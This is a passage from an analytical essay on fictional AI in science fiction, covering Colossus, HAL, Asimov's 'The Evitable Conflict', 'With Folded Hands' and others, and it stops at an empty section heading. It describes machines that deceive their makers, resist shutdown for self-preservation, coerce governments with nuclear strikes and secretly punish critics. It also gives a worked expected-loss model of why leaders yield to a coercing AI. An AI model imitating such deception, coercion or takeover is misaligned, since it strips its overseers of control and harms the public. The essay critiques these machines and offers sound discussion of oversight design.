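Brunner's novel exposes what powerful people have done but protects what ordinary people say in confidence. The town of Precipice, where Haflinger takes refuge, runs a telephone service called Hearing Aid. Anyone can call and talk about anything, and the person who answers only listens and never passes it on. Another worm prevents the government from eavesdropping. Joe doesn't distinguish between powerful and ordinary people, and most of his victims are married couples.

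If a program releases only some secrets, somebody has to choose which ones, and Haflinger does this for the whole country without asking anybody. Brunner makes it easy to side with Haflinger by having the government order a nuclear strike on Precipice. A reader who trusted the government a little more or Haflinger a little less might not like one programmer choosing what everybody should know. Brunner seems to have felt some of this difficulty, because he ends the book with a national vote on how to share wealth and knowledge and leaves out the result.

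### Oracles that hold something back

A machine that answers questions can still keep enormous secrets. In Beyer's *The Deadly Thinkers* (1951), scientists type problems into a computer called Urei, which answers from the facts they have fed it. It reports the percentage of doubtful facts that went into a solution, and when it can't solve a problem it lights up the words "Insufficient data". Except on matters of its own maintenance, it tells people only what they are clever enough to ask for. Urei later describes this as a rule that leaves human progress up to humans.

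It has also become conscious and learned to control people's movements, and it conceals both facts. A physicist named Benton grows suspicious when he turns a newspaper to page 31 without meaning to. His superior, Dr Albie, tests the idea by showing Urei the first halves of articles on three subjects while Benton watches a set of thought detectors. Whenever an article is about tension with the Eastern Alliance, Beyer's version of the Soviet bloc, Albie turns to the second half without noticing. The detectors' needles jump to their highest readings and stay there. When Benton looks at them again after leaving the building, they are all back at zero.

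Benton talks to Urei, doesn't trust its assurances and decides to destroy it. He hides his plan from a mind reader by working equations in his head, and he gets as far as the power-house before Urei makes him choose the wrong key. It then shows him that the reactor has been dead for years. Urei runs on another source of energy, which technicians installed on its instructions and don't remember installing. It has also manipulated the rulers of the Eastern Alliance to prevent a war in which it expected to be a target. It admits it lied to Benton the night before, when it claimed to have taken information from his mind.

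Benton gets one secret out of Urei by reasoning out where the energy device must be, which Urei then confirms. He can then offer to explain human psychology in return for knowledge of how the device works. Beyer treats this as a happy ending, and Benton goes back to work smiling. But because Urei answers only good questions, it can still hide anything from people who don't suspect it. Albie still knows nothing, and the rest of the world believes that the Eastern Alliance changed course by itself.

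The machine in Stecher's *Perfect Answer* (1958) shares what it knows much more freely. Two explorers, Bates and Farnum, have visited twelve inhabited planets and found civilisation in decay on all of them. The thirteenth has fine cities, excellent parties and a machine called the Oracle, which answers everyone promptly and never in riddles. It has told the inhabitants how to build translators and avoid hangovers. The great building where scholars once lived is empty because nobody sees any point in learning what the Oracle already knows.

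The Oracle freely tells the visitors that it is a weapon. A distant civilisation discovered early humans, thought them dangerously clever and warlike, and considered ruling or exterminating them, but instead sent out several thousand machines that give accurate answers. Farnum sees that a society with an Oracle stops thinking and neglects its colonies, and that somebody then steals the machine and leaves behind people who can no longer look after themselves. Bates, who sees a chance to rule the galaxy, asks whether the machine could answer only him, and it says that it can arrange this for as long as he lives.

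Farnum tries to stop Bates by shooting him in the legs, but hits him in the back and kills him. The ship needs a crew of two, so Farnum is now stranded and can't warn Earth. He sets off to ask the Oracle for help, promising himself that it will be "only one" question. The Oracle hasn't deceived either man and has even warned them what it is for, but the warning makes no difference because each wants something only the Oracle can provide.

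The Oracle won't explain how people could destroy it. Joe's network gave away this kind of information when it told the narrator where to find Joe. An oracle that keeps this one secret can safely be very open about everything else.

### Would it be better if machines could not conceal anything?

If a machine cannot conceal anything, people can question it, including about itself. This is the best argument for building one, and Leinster's ending is the clearest example. Such a machine would also be of little use to a government that wanted to lie to its citizens, and an official who dislikes this has a reason to call it defective.

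But somebody has to think of the right question. Joe's engineers had a truthful machine in front of them for two days while the town's money moved from account to account, and only one repairman thought to ask it about the cause. People also need a way to check the answers. When Bates asks how the planet's inhabitants know that the Oracle always tells the truth, his guide replies that the Oracle told them so. In *2001*, by contrast, Mission Control catches HAL's mistake by comparing HAL with two other computers and testing the part, and neither check depends on HAL being honest.

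The objection to a machine that tells everybody everything is that it will arm whoever asks. Joe's good answers don't make up for the bad ones, because the sobering drink would have been just as useful a year later, while a single successful question from the Superior Man gang could have done permanent harm. More openness doesn't solve this problem, since the people asking for weapons are using the machine's service exactly as offered.

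Most of these stories leave out a compromise in which the machine may refuse to answer but may not lie. Leinster's censor circuits worked this way until Joe disabled them, openly telling users when they blocked a request. The designer in *Person of Interest* goes further and lets his surveillance machine give out only a number. The officials in HAL's story couldn't accept an open refusal because they wanted to hide the existence of a secret, which a refusal can reveal.

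Suppose Bowman thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that his mission has a hidden purpose, and he asks HAL about it. If HAL always declines to answer when there is a hidden purpose, what Bowman learns from a refusal depends on how often HAL would also decline when there isn't one.

| How often HAL declines when there is no secret | Chance of a secret after HAL declines |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1 time in 10 | About 9% |
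| Every time | 1% |

To protect the secret completely without lying, HAL would have to refuse all such questions on every voyage, including those with no secret. This is why governments that "neither confirm nor deny" a report try to give the same reply to false reports as to true ones. The policy can work, but it makes the machine less useful to honest people, and it has to begin before there is any secret to keep.

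Ordering a machine to deceive people is worse than letting it answer openly or refuse to answer, at least when they depend on it for their safety. Once HAL is hiding one thing, Bowman can't tell whether its report about the antenna is also deceptive. Users can also get real AI models to reveal information the models were instructed to withhold, so an order to conceal may damage trust without protecting the secret.

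Clarke's story is fiction, and he could easily have written a HAL that kept quiet, but the mistake he describes is a practical one that the officials could have avoided. They gave the secret to HAL, the one member of the expedition that had to talk to Bowman and Poole every day. They had already recorded a briefing for the crew to hear on arrival, and they could have put the instructions for completing the mission without a crew in the same sealed file, for HAL to open only if the astronauts died.

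## The machine that takes command: Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer controls a country's nuclear missiles from inside a mountain that nobody can enter, whereas HAL runs one spaceship and Bowman can take its memory apart by hand. Jones, a British writer, is said to have served as a Royal Navy commander throughout the Second World War (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Jones, D F*). Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) follows the same plot but changes several of the deaths and the last line.

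### A computer that nobody can touch

The American government builds Colossus to decide when to use nuclear weapons. The film opens with the computer's designer, Charles Forbin, alone inside its installation in the Rocky Mountains. He switches Colossus on, walks out and seals the doors behind him. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, and Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) describes a "deadly radioactive moat" around the computer. From then on, even Forbin can reach it only through terminals in Washington and at his programming office in California. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* quotes Forbin's claim that Colossus has more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices monitoring radio, television, satellite data and other signals from all over the world.

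The President then tells the public that a machine has been responsible for the defence of the free world since three o'clock that morning. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) reproduces his speech, in which he explains that Colossus will study intelligence reports, decide whether an attack is coming and launch whatever weapons it thinks appropriate. He says it has no fear, hate or envy, and cannot act unless there is a threat. That last promise means very little, because Colossus also decides what counts as a threat. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes almost the same lines from the novel.

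Jones's novel gives its characters more warning than Sargent's film does. In the novel, Forbin has doubts about giving a machine such power, but the President dismisses them. When a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that everyone else should be made to read it (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*). In the film, Forbin is proud of his work at first and is slower to worry.

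### Guardian and the private language

Soon after the handover, Colossus reports that another system like it exists. The news embarrasses the director of the CIA, whose agency had noticed a large Soviet defence project but had not found out what it was. The Soviet Union then announces Guardian, a computer that controls its own missiles. In the film, Guardian's parts are spread over several sites.

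Colossus asks for a connection to Guardian. In the novel, the request worries Forbin because, as the publisher Hachette Australia puts it, the computer he built "shouldn't be able to ask at all". He agrees anyway, because learning more about a Soviet weapon seems to be part of Colossus's job. Both governments approve the link.

The two computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours Forbin's team finds a new statement about gravitation in the printouts. By then the machines are using their own language, which no human can read. Each government has connected its most secret military system to the enemy's and cannot tell what either machine is giving away, so the two leaders agree to cut the link.

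The computers demand their connection back. In the film the President refuses, against Forbin's wishes, as Young notes in *Colossus [1970]*. Colossus announces on its display that action will be taken, and then that it has launched a missile at the Soviet Union. Guardian fires one at Texas. Neither computer will shoot down the other's missile until the connection is restored.

In the novel, both leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles in flight, although the explosions kill thousands of people. In the harsher film version, the Americans restore their side of the connection in time and Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets are late, and the American missile destroys an oil complex in Siberia and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets said they were trying to reconnect and ran out of time. Both governments then lie about it. The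 Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

### Forbin bargains for private hours

In the film, Forbin flies to Rome to meet Kuprin, who designed Guardian, while they can still talk in private. Colossus asks where Forbin is, and his colleagues eventually tell it. The machines threaten Moscow, so Soviet agents shoot Kuprin in front of Forbin before the two men can speak. Colossus explains that Kuprin had become redundant, since it already had Forbin. In the novel the designer is called Kupri, and Guardian has Soviet agents behead him for "anti-machine activities".

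Colossus now keeps Forbin under guard and watches him through cameras and microphones, even in the bathroom. It sets when he eats, drinks and exercises, and corrects the way he mixes a martini. At his last unwatched meeting with his staff, Forbin asks a colleague, Cleo Markham, to pose as his mistress so that she can carry messages. He then tells Colossus that he needs privacy for sex. It asks how many nights a week he requires, and he says every night. Colossus answers, "Not want. Require" (quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*), and he settles for four. The two must undress in front of the camera before Colossus turns it off. They spend the unwatched hours discussing sabotage, and eventually fall in love.

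Cold War governments kept files that citizens could not see, but Colossus does not let the people who built it keep secrets. The chief designer of this secret weapon has to give a reason for closing his bedroom door. Colossus still keeps secrets of its own. It never translates its conversations with Guardian, and it does not reveal the plots it has discovered until it is ready to punish the plotters.

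Forbin's trick works because sensors cannot measure how much sex a man needs. Dellinger describes the subject as beyond Colossus's understanding, so Colossus has to rely on what Forbin tells it. Multivac had the same difficulty with people's innermost thoughts, but it could compare each answer with billions of others, while Colossus has only the word of a prisoner with a good reason to lie.

### The sabotage and the final broadcast

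Nobody can attack the mountain that houses Colossus, so Forbin decides to disarm the nuclear missiles it controls. American and Soviet engineers will replace the missiles' triggers with dummies during routine maintenance. In the film, they expect this to take three years. One of the programmers also proposes a faster plan to overload Colossus by altering an ordinary test program.

By now Colossus has had the scientists build it a voice. It announces that it has merged with Guardian and orders both countries to point their missiles at the nations it does not yet control. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them, so it needs human crews to retarget them. The order delights the conspirators because it gives the crews an excuse to open up the missiles much sooner than planned.

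The attempt to overload Colossus fails first. Colossus notices it immediately and has guards shoot the two men responsible outside Forbin's window, where their bodies must stay for 24 hours. It lets the work on the triggers continue. Then it has every major television and radio network connected to it and introduces itself to the public as the voice of World Control. It offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It says it has known about the dummy triggers all along, and sets off two warheads in their silos, one in each country, while the crews are still working on them. It also admits that it killed thousands of people to establish control, which conflicts with the stories about a test flight and a meteorite.

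The novel ends with more deaths. Colossus detonates a warhead that crews have tampered with in an American silo, then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. Forbin begs the computer to kill him.

In both versions, Colossus also wants a larger successor built on an island emptied of its inhabitants. The island is the Isle of Wight in Jones's novel and Crete, which has half a million inhabitants, in the film. Colossus leaves people to decide where to move the islanders.

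### Why Colossus disobeys

Colossus's makers told it to prevent war, and it never abandons that instruction. War remains possible as long as a president or a premier can launch missiles, or disconnect the computer that might stop them. Colossus therefore takes away these leaders' power to command, disobeying its makers in order to do what they asked. Strange Horizons similarly concludes from the film that the machine must control humanity, the source of war, to secure peace.

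Unlike HAL, which had two conflicting orders, Colossus has one main order and nothing important to limit it. Nobody told it that elected leaders must remain in charge, or that it must not kill people to get its way. Sci-fi Interfaces connects its behaviour with "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and improving oneself. Colossus needs missiles, better hardware and obedient people to prevent war, and it would need much the same things to abolish famine.

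Critics have offered other explanations. *Colossus*, an online essay about the film, interprets the two computers as children of the post-war generation rebelling against their parents, and attributes to Colossus a drive for power and self-preservation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as developing ambitions of its own. The plot makes sense without these motives, though the computer's arrogant manner leaves room for them. Colossus's programme isn't original either. In his speech, the President hopes for an end to war and famine and for "the human millennium", an age of peace and plenty. Colossus promises the same things in its broadcast, and uses the same phrase.

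Colossus prevents war by firing nuclear missiles, which is awkward for this account. It says thousands had to die so that millions would not die later. That would follow from an instruction to minimize deaths from war, but nothing in the President's speech suggests that anyone discussed what "prevent" would allow.

### Why the governments give in

In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Pynadath (2007) jokes that Colossus hardly needs its superior intelligence, because it could succeed with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The following analysis of why that rule is enough is original to this report. Neither Jones nor Sargent spells out the leaders' reasoning, and the numbers are illustrative.

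Suppose refusing a demand brings a loss L with probability p. The expected loss from refusing is p × L, so a government that wants to keep its losses down will obey whenever obeying brings a smaller loss. Let the loss from one missile strike be 100 units.

When Colossus first demands its link back, the leaders have never seen a computer attack anyone. Suppose a strike counts as a loss of 100 and they put its chance at 5%. Refusing then has an expected loss of 5, while restoring the link might lose them 15 in military secrets, so they refuse. If they put the chance at 90% once the missiles are in the air, the expected loss from refusing rises to 90, and they obey. The later demands might go as follows.

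| Demand | Cost of obeying | Expected cost of refusing | Total given up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the link | 15 | 90 | 15 |
| Let the machine watch Forbin day and night | 5 | 90 | 20 |
| Aim the missiles at other countries | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Empty an island and build a larger computer | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Accept the machine's permanent rule | 85 | 90 | 215 |

The government loses less than 90 from each concession, so it makes all five and loses 215 in total. It would have refused if Colossus had demanded everything at once, since 215 is far more than 90. The last concession looks small only because the earlier ones have already taken most of what the government had to lose. In practice, the concessions would also make refusing more harmful, because missiles aimed at more countries can do more damage.

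Even leaders who foresaw this would gain little by refusing at the start and accepting one strike. Colossus would still have its missiles and could repeat the demand, so the government would lose the city and face the same choice again. Seeing the danger early would help only if the government could use the time to disarm the machine.

This is why the same leaders obey Colossus in public and sabotage it in secret. Suppose they would win back the 215 units if the sabotage succeeded and lose another 100 if it were discovered. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 100/315, or about 32%, so Forbin's colleagues don't have to be confident that it will work to try it.

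The high value of p matters most. A human leader who threatens a nuclear strike may be bluffing, because the enemy could strike back. Colossus has shown that it will kill, and it has little to fear from retaliation because it is inside a mountain and its partner controls the enemy's missiles.

The calculation holds only if leaders would give up freedom to save enough lives. Some wouldn't, and the SFFWorld reviewer doubts that the world's powers would accept such a ruler. But a leader who would rather die than obey would also be making that choice for millions of citizens who may not agree.

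### What has to go wrong

Colossus must control the weapons directly. If it could only advise a general to fire, its threats would depend on the general, and p would fall almost to zero. The President gives up this human check in the opening scenes because he wants fast decisions unaffected by human moods.

There must also be no way to override the machine. Sci-fi Interfaces accepts most of the film but finds it hard to believe that anyone would have thought this a good idea. The novel's reason is that safeguards would make Colossus vulnerable, which the SFFWorld reviewer finds plausible but not great. Pynadath has a better explanation. HAL came from a space programme and had a shutdown procedure, while Colossus came from a military programme whose designers were thinking about Soviet saboteurs. A spy could use any switch that Forbin could use, and in the novel one of Forbin's senior colleagues,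 Jack Fisher, is a Soviet spy. The problem was real, but the designers solved it by locking everybody out. They might instead have required several people in different places to act together, which would have stopped Fisher without stopping Forbin.

The plot also requires Colossus never to make a mistake about its own defence. It misses the point of Markham's visits, but it detects everything she and Forbin plan. This matters most in the overload attempt, where a single lapse could have finished the machine. The missile plan was much weaker, because Colossus had to notice only one dummy trigger to discover it and would still have had plenty of working missiles. If there were 1,000 missiles and Colossus had only a 1% chance of noticing each dummy trigger, the chance of its noticing none would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

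Finally, the takeover depends on the two rival governments cooperating too late. Each builds its computer in secret, so neither can ask the other to leave in a manual control. They first act together when they cut the link, which provokes the machines, and their scientists try to meet only after the machines have started killing people. The governments might have prevented all of this by talking frankly before either switched on its computer, but each would have had to reveal a secret weapon, and the Cold War gave them strong reasons to keep it hidden.

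### The case for Colossus

Colossus defends its rule by its results. Sci-fi Interfaces estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people through history, and observes that something that thinks in numbers would readily accept a million deaths to save a billion people. Nuclear weapons make the argument stronger. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and such a war would kill 500 million people, it would cause 5 million deaths a year on average, and the chance of it happening within fifty years is about 40%. If Colossus can reduce this risk to zero, the number of people it kills in the film is small by comparison. Within a few years, the expected number of lives saved might exceed even the deaths from the destruction of Los Angeles.

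Colossus can also argue that people have less freedom to lose than they think. Before it took control, a few men in Washington and Moscow could have killed everyone without consulting them. The computer takes that power from both sides and has no nation to favour. It tells its audience that being ruled by a machine hurts human pride less than being ruled by other humans. Sargent seems to have taken this argument seriously. According to Frame Rated's *Colossus*, he wanted viewers to fear at first that the machine would take over, and by the end to fear that it wouldn't.

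Sci-fi Interfaces replies that the real Cold War ended without a dictator, thanks to public pressure, diplomacy and people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. The world may have been lucky, though, and surviving once doesn't prove that the danger was small. Petrov's example still counts against Colossus, because he prevented a possible disaster by not trusting a machine, and under Colossus nobody would be in a position to do that.

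The more serious weakness is that people have only Colossus's word that it can govern well. It has shown that it can do mathematics and frighten governments, but neither is evidence that it can end famine. It also showed poor judgement by destroying the Siberian town while the Soviets were trying to obey. A government that kills people for complying too slowly gives them less safety than it promises. Human rulers make worse mistakes, but people can sometimes remove them. Because nobody can remove Colossus, even a small chance that it is wrong about something important could eventually lead to more harm than the wars it prevents.

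Colossus doesn't answer these objections. It could have used its broadcast to show its forecasts and explain why milder methods would fail, but it only promises that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, and it tells Forbin that one day he will love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel's last word is "Never?" In the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the machine.

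## The machine that governs for people's own good

Colossus fires missiles to take power and then announces its rule on television. The computers in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) threaten nobody, and hardly anyone notices that they are ruling. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to protect people take over their daily lives openly. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), a computer settles an American election by questioning one man.

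### From protecting a person to protecting humanity

Asimov worked out his Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, according to Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology. They first appeared explicitly in *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

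"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines, one for each region of Earth, run the economy. They count as robots, so the First Law binds them. Famine and unemployment have disappeared, but Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little.

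Nobody can inspect the Machines for faults. Mathematicians designed a computer that helped design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human could follow the result. Byerley asked one Machine to account for the surplus steel, and it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

He then discovers that the people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which wants to get rid of the Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks the Machines are causing the failures deliberately.

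1. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the First Law forbids harming humanity as a whole, or standing by while it comes to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The likeliest cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore look after themselves first.
5. They must move their few powerful opponents into jobs where they can do no damage, while hurting them as little as possible.
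6. People would be unhappy to learn about this, so the Machines must not tell them.

By step 4, self-preservation has moved from last in the original Laws to first. A Machine would also disobey an order to switch off, because obeying would allow humanity to come to harm.

Most of this depends on the first step. The original First Law protects each person separately, while the new one lets a Machine hurt one person for the benefit of others. Suppose a critic raises the chance of the Machines' destruction by one in a million, and their destruction would put each of Earth's 3.3 billion people out of work for a year. The expected loss is 3,300 years of work. A Machine could keep the critic unemployed for life and still prevent a much larger expected loss than it caused. Calvin insists that a Machine cannot harm anyone "more than minimally", but the minimum is whatever harm it takes to stop the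 person, which could be a lot for a determined opponent.

### How the Machines deal with opponents

So far the Machines have been gentle. Rama Vrasayana was running an iodine plant when a rival opened a more efficient one in the same city. The Machine would normally have warned him to modernise or merge, but this time it did not. His plant failed, and he now works for the rival in a less responsible job. The mining company is selling its Spanish mine, and Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose their positions.

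Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, suffered more. Part of the cutting caved in, and when officials ran his figures through the Machine again, the new answer allowed for heavy rain and his did not. He protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, and resigned. If Calvin is right, he was telling the truth, and the Machine gave him a dangerous answer and later let him take the blame. Nobody died in the cave-in, but people could have, and that is a lot to risk to remove one engineer.

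Calvin also argues that disobeying the Machines is useless, because they allow for it. Suppose the best output for a steelworks is 900 tons a month and its director always makes 10% less than the Machine tells him to. The Machine tells him to make 1,000 tons, and he makes 900. This works only if people are predictable, which nobody in the Society seems to have considered. If the director tossed a coin each month to decide whether to obey or make 20% less, he would make either 1,000 tons or 800, and the Machine could get only the average right.

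Calvin's evidence is weaker than her confidence suggests. If 1 in 20 senior people in industry belonged to the Society, the chance of both Vrasayana and Villafranca being members by coincidence would be 1 in 400. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but their membership fits Byerley's theory as well as hers. She points out that the members have all done badly, but he expects that too, since ignoring good advice costs money. She also treats the Machine's refusal to explain as a sign that it is hiding something, though a faulty Machine might have given the same reply. She admits that her theory is a guess based on a lifetime's work with robots.

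The regional officials have an innocent explanation for everything. The one in Shanghai says that waste is still under a tenth of one percent of production. Byerley reminds him that it used to be nearer a thousandth of one percent, so it may have risen a hundredfold. The official attributes the increase to growth and complexity. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, warns Byerley against believing that "the Machine knows all". Cotton buyers, for example, judge a bale by feeling a tuft of it, but they can't explain what they are feeling for, so nobody can give the Machine the data. Mackenzie is right about cotton, but the Machines can find out who their enemies are and where they work without knowing everything.

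### The one secret they keep

The Machines will answer almost any question about the economy, but they keep their own rule secret. HAL hides the purpose of its mission because officials order it to, but the Machines have no such orders. In Calvin's account, they deceive people out of kindness, because the law that makes them look after people also stops them from revealing a truth that "may hurt our pride".

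When Byerley asks about the steel, the Machine at least refuses openly instead of making up a reason. The refusal makes him suspicious, so he goes to Calvin, who tells him everything. Five years later she also tells a reporter. Asimov doesn't say whether the Machines failed to foresee this or the knowledge does less harm than she believes.

A rule against upsetting people could justify hiding almost any mistake a government makes. It would apply most strongly to the worst mistakes, since those would upset people most.

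### "With Folded Hands"

The machines in Williamson's story are open about what they are doing. The story appeared in 1947 in *Astounding Science Fiction*, which published "The Evitable Conflict" three years later. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds a new shop nearby. It belongs to the Humanoid Institute and is staffed only by small black robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, and it "knows all that happens on many worlds".

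The humanoids start by advertising a free trial to every household, with a booklet that shows a woman slaving over a stove and then relaxing while a humanoid serves her. One of Underhill's salesmen accepts a humanoid and resigns, because it says he needn't work any more. The bank stops lending to Underhill because he now has such a strong competitor. A humanoid asks him to sign over his property and suggests that he consult his attorney, but law firms in the capital are already closing. Nobody has voted for any of this, but each person who accepts the free trial makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

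When Underhill absent-mindedly drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him, but not to punish him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Later the humanoids install doors that people can't open themselves. Underhill's daughter gives up her music because she will never play as well as the humanoids. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

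The humanoids put protection ahead of obedience, much as Asimov's robots do. They tell Underhill that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another", which is close to what Calvin says about the Machines. But the Machines protect humanity as a whole, so they can let Vrasayana burn his fingers on a stove. The humanoids guard every person from every danger, and nearly everything people enjoy doing has some risk. A person also can't consent to the risk, because the Prime Directive makes no exception for people who know what they are doing.

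Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids after his scientific discoveries led to a war that ruined his planet. He wanted machines that nobody could turn into weapons, so he made the Prime Directive impossible to alter. He has spent nearly fifty years running away from the humanoids. He and Underhill try to stop the distant brain and fail, and the humanoids operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they then say that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. The humanoids are open about the Prime Directive, but they keep secret that a man designed it and thought it was a mistake.

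In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, Williamson told the critic Larry McCaffery (1991) that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him feel that inventions developed "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously. In his notes, the theme was that the perfect machine would be perfectly destructive. He connected the story only much later with his childhood on an isolated ranch, where adults protected him from every danger and he felt trapped by people he "couldn't hate" because he loved them. Underhill has a similar difficulty with the humanoids, which are polite and mean well, so he feels foolish when he wants to hit one.

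McCaffery describes Asimov's fiction as elegantly reasoned but passionless, and finds a deep ambivalence about the value of reason in *The Humanoids*, Williamson's novel on the same theme. The contrast is a little unfair to Asimov, since Byerley is horrified at the end of "The Evitable Conflict". Williamson still wanted people to keep their machines. In the same interview, he says that society has probably lost too much of its old faith in technology and cannot survive without it.

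### One voter decides an election

The computer in "Franchise" has much less power. Multivac already has billions of facts about the United States, but it still needs data on how a human mind reacts to them. For the election of 2008, it chooses the most representative American, a shop clerk in Indiana named Norman Muller. Instruments measure his body's responses while he answers questions on subjects like the price of eggs, but nobody asks which candidate he prefers. Multivac then works out who wins every office in the country, and Muller, who didn't want to be chosen, ends up proud of his role.

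Asimov was taking the UNIVAC forecast of 1952 to a logical, or perhaps absurd, conclusion. He later admitted that he had thought "UNIVAC" meant a computer with one vacuum tube, and had named his own "Multivac" because it would have many. An ordinary poll could not rely on a single voter. If 52% of voters favour one candidate, a voter picked at random will favour that candidate only 52% of the time, while a majority of 1,000 random voters will do so about 90% of the time. Multivac must therefore have predicted almost the whole result before Muller takes part.

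Even if Multivac's predictions are perfect, the losers can't check the result. After an ordinary election, they can ask for a recount and see for themselves that more people voted for the other side, but Multivac picks the winner after questioning only Muller, so there are no votes to recount. One purpose of elections is to let voters surprise the government, and voters who have changed their minds for reasons Multivac doesn't understand have no way to do that.

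### How the three systems compare

| | "The Evitable Conflict" | "With Folded Hands" | "Franchise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Engineers wrote the First Law, and the Machines widened it | Sledge, alone | People, who wanted a quicker way to hold elections |
| Who may change it? | Nobody, if Calvin is right | Nobody, because Sledge designed it that way | Politicians, but Multivac names the winners |
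| Do citizens know? | They know that the Machines give economic advice, but not that they remove opponents | Yes, the humanoids tell everyone | Yes, and Muller becomes famous |
| Can anyone leave? | No, the four regions cover the inhabited Earth | Only to a planet the humanoids haven't reached | Perhaps by emigrating |

"Franchise" is the best case because people could still abolish the system, at least in theory. But the politicians who would have to do it owe their jobs to Multivac and might not want to.

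Secrecy matters more in some of these stories than in others. Underhill knows exactly what the humanoids are doing, but this doesn't help him because he has no one to complain to and soon nowhere to go. Secrecy matters more in Byerley's world, because he says people follow the Machines out of wisdom and not because anyone forces them to. If people don't know that the Machines punish critics, they have never agreed to that.

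### The case for rule by machine

Byerley makes the case for the Machines before he becomes worried about them. He says Europeans fought for centuries over which royal family or religion should dominate, and later over colonies. Each time people thought only force could settle the question, but it never did, and the quarrel eventually faded as society changed. Once countries had atomic weapons, it was too dangerous to keep fighting until a quarrel faded. The Machines removed the cause of the next wars by giving everybody enough. Stanisław Lem, who wrote *Golem XIV*, admired the story's central idea and valued it as serious thinking about the future.

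In "Evidence", an earlier story about the same characters, Calvin, who believes that Byerley is a robot, adds that a robot official would be incapable of corruption, stupidity or prejudice. Human officials compare poorly. When Byerley thinks that the Society is causing trouble, he plans to outlaw it and make everyone in a responsible job swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this would take away some civil liberties. The Machines only remove a few men from their jobs, so most members of the Society would be better off under the Machines' policy than under Byerley's.

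Calvin also denies that humanity is losing anything. She says people never controlled their future because they were always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and the fortunes of war. This is her weakest argument. People have slowly gained some control over such forces by studying them and trying things out, but the Machines study people in return, single out those who object to them and cancel out what they try.

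### The case against it

Nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" or "With Folded Hands" can appeal the machines' decisions. Villafranca can only ask the Machine he accuses to check its own work. Underhill can refuse to sign, but the humanoids wait until he has no business left.

The other great danger is that the Machines have the wrong goal. Calvin says, as reassurance, that nobody knows what is ultimately good for humanity, but that the Machines will take people there without telling them. It might be a simple farming life, anarchy, or a society divided into castes. But if the Machines were wrong about castes, the first people to notice would lose their jobs. The Machines might be right about steel and still be wrong about this, because steel output is easier to measure than a good life.

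The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted by Deseret News (2026), says that applying principles such as Asimov's takes enormous social knowledge. A robot that sees somebody holding a knife over a fallen soldier has to work out whether that person is an attacker or a medic. Judging what will harm billions of people over centuries is far harder. Asimov came to see the problem. His later novels formalized the widened law as the "Zeroth Law", and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) the robot Daneel admits that robots could never apply it with confidence, because they can judge an injury to a person but humanity is an abstraction.

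Letting people correct the machine is the obvious remedy, but Sledge had a good reason not to. He had seen what governments did with his earlier discoveries, and a tyrant could change any directive that a decent person could. His solution protected people from human tyrants but not from the humanoids, which were tyrants themselves. He could have required many people on several planets to agree to any change to the directive, which would have been slow but would have kept correction possible. Instead he decided alone, and by the time he knew he was wrong, the humanoids no longer depended on him.

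Deseret News concludes that Asimov leaves readers to choose between Byerley, who finds the Machines' rule horrible, and Calvin, who finds it wonderful. Asimov leans towards Calvin by giving her the last word, but she is almost seventy, has always preferred robots to people, and won't have to live under the Machines for long.

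## The machine that declines to serve

Asimov's Machines and Williamson's humanoids disobey people to look after them, but the computers in Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1956) and Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) disobey and otherwise leave people alone. Clarke's computer refuses military work because its designer built it to, while Lem's refuses even though its builders did everything they could to make it loyal.

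### Karl and the designer's conscience

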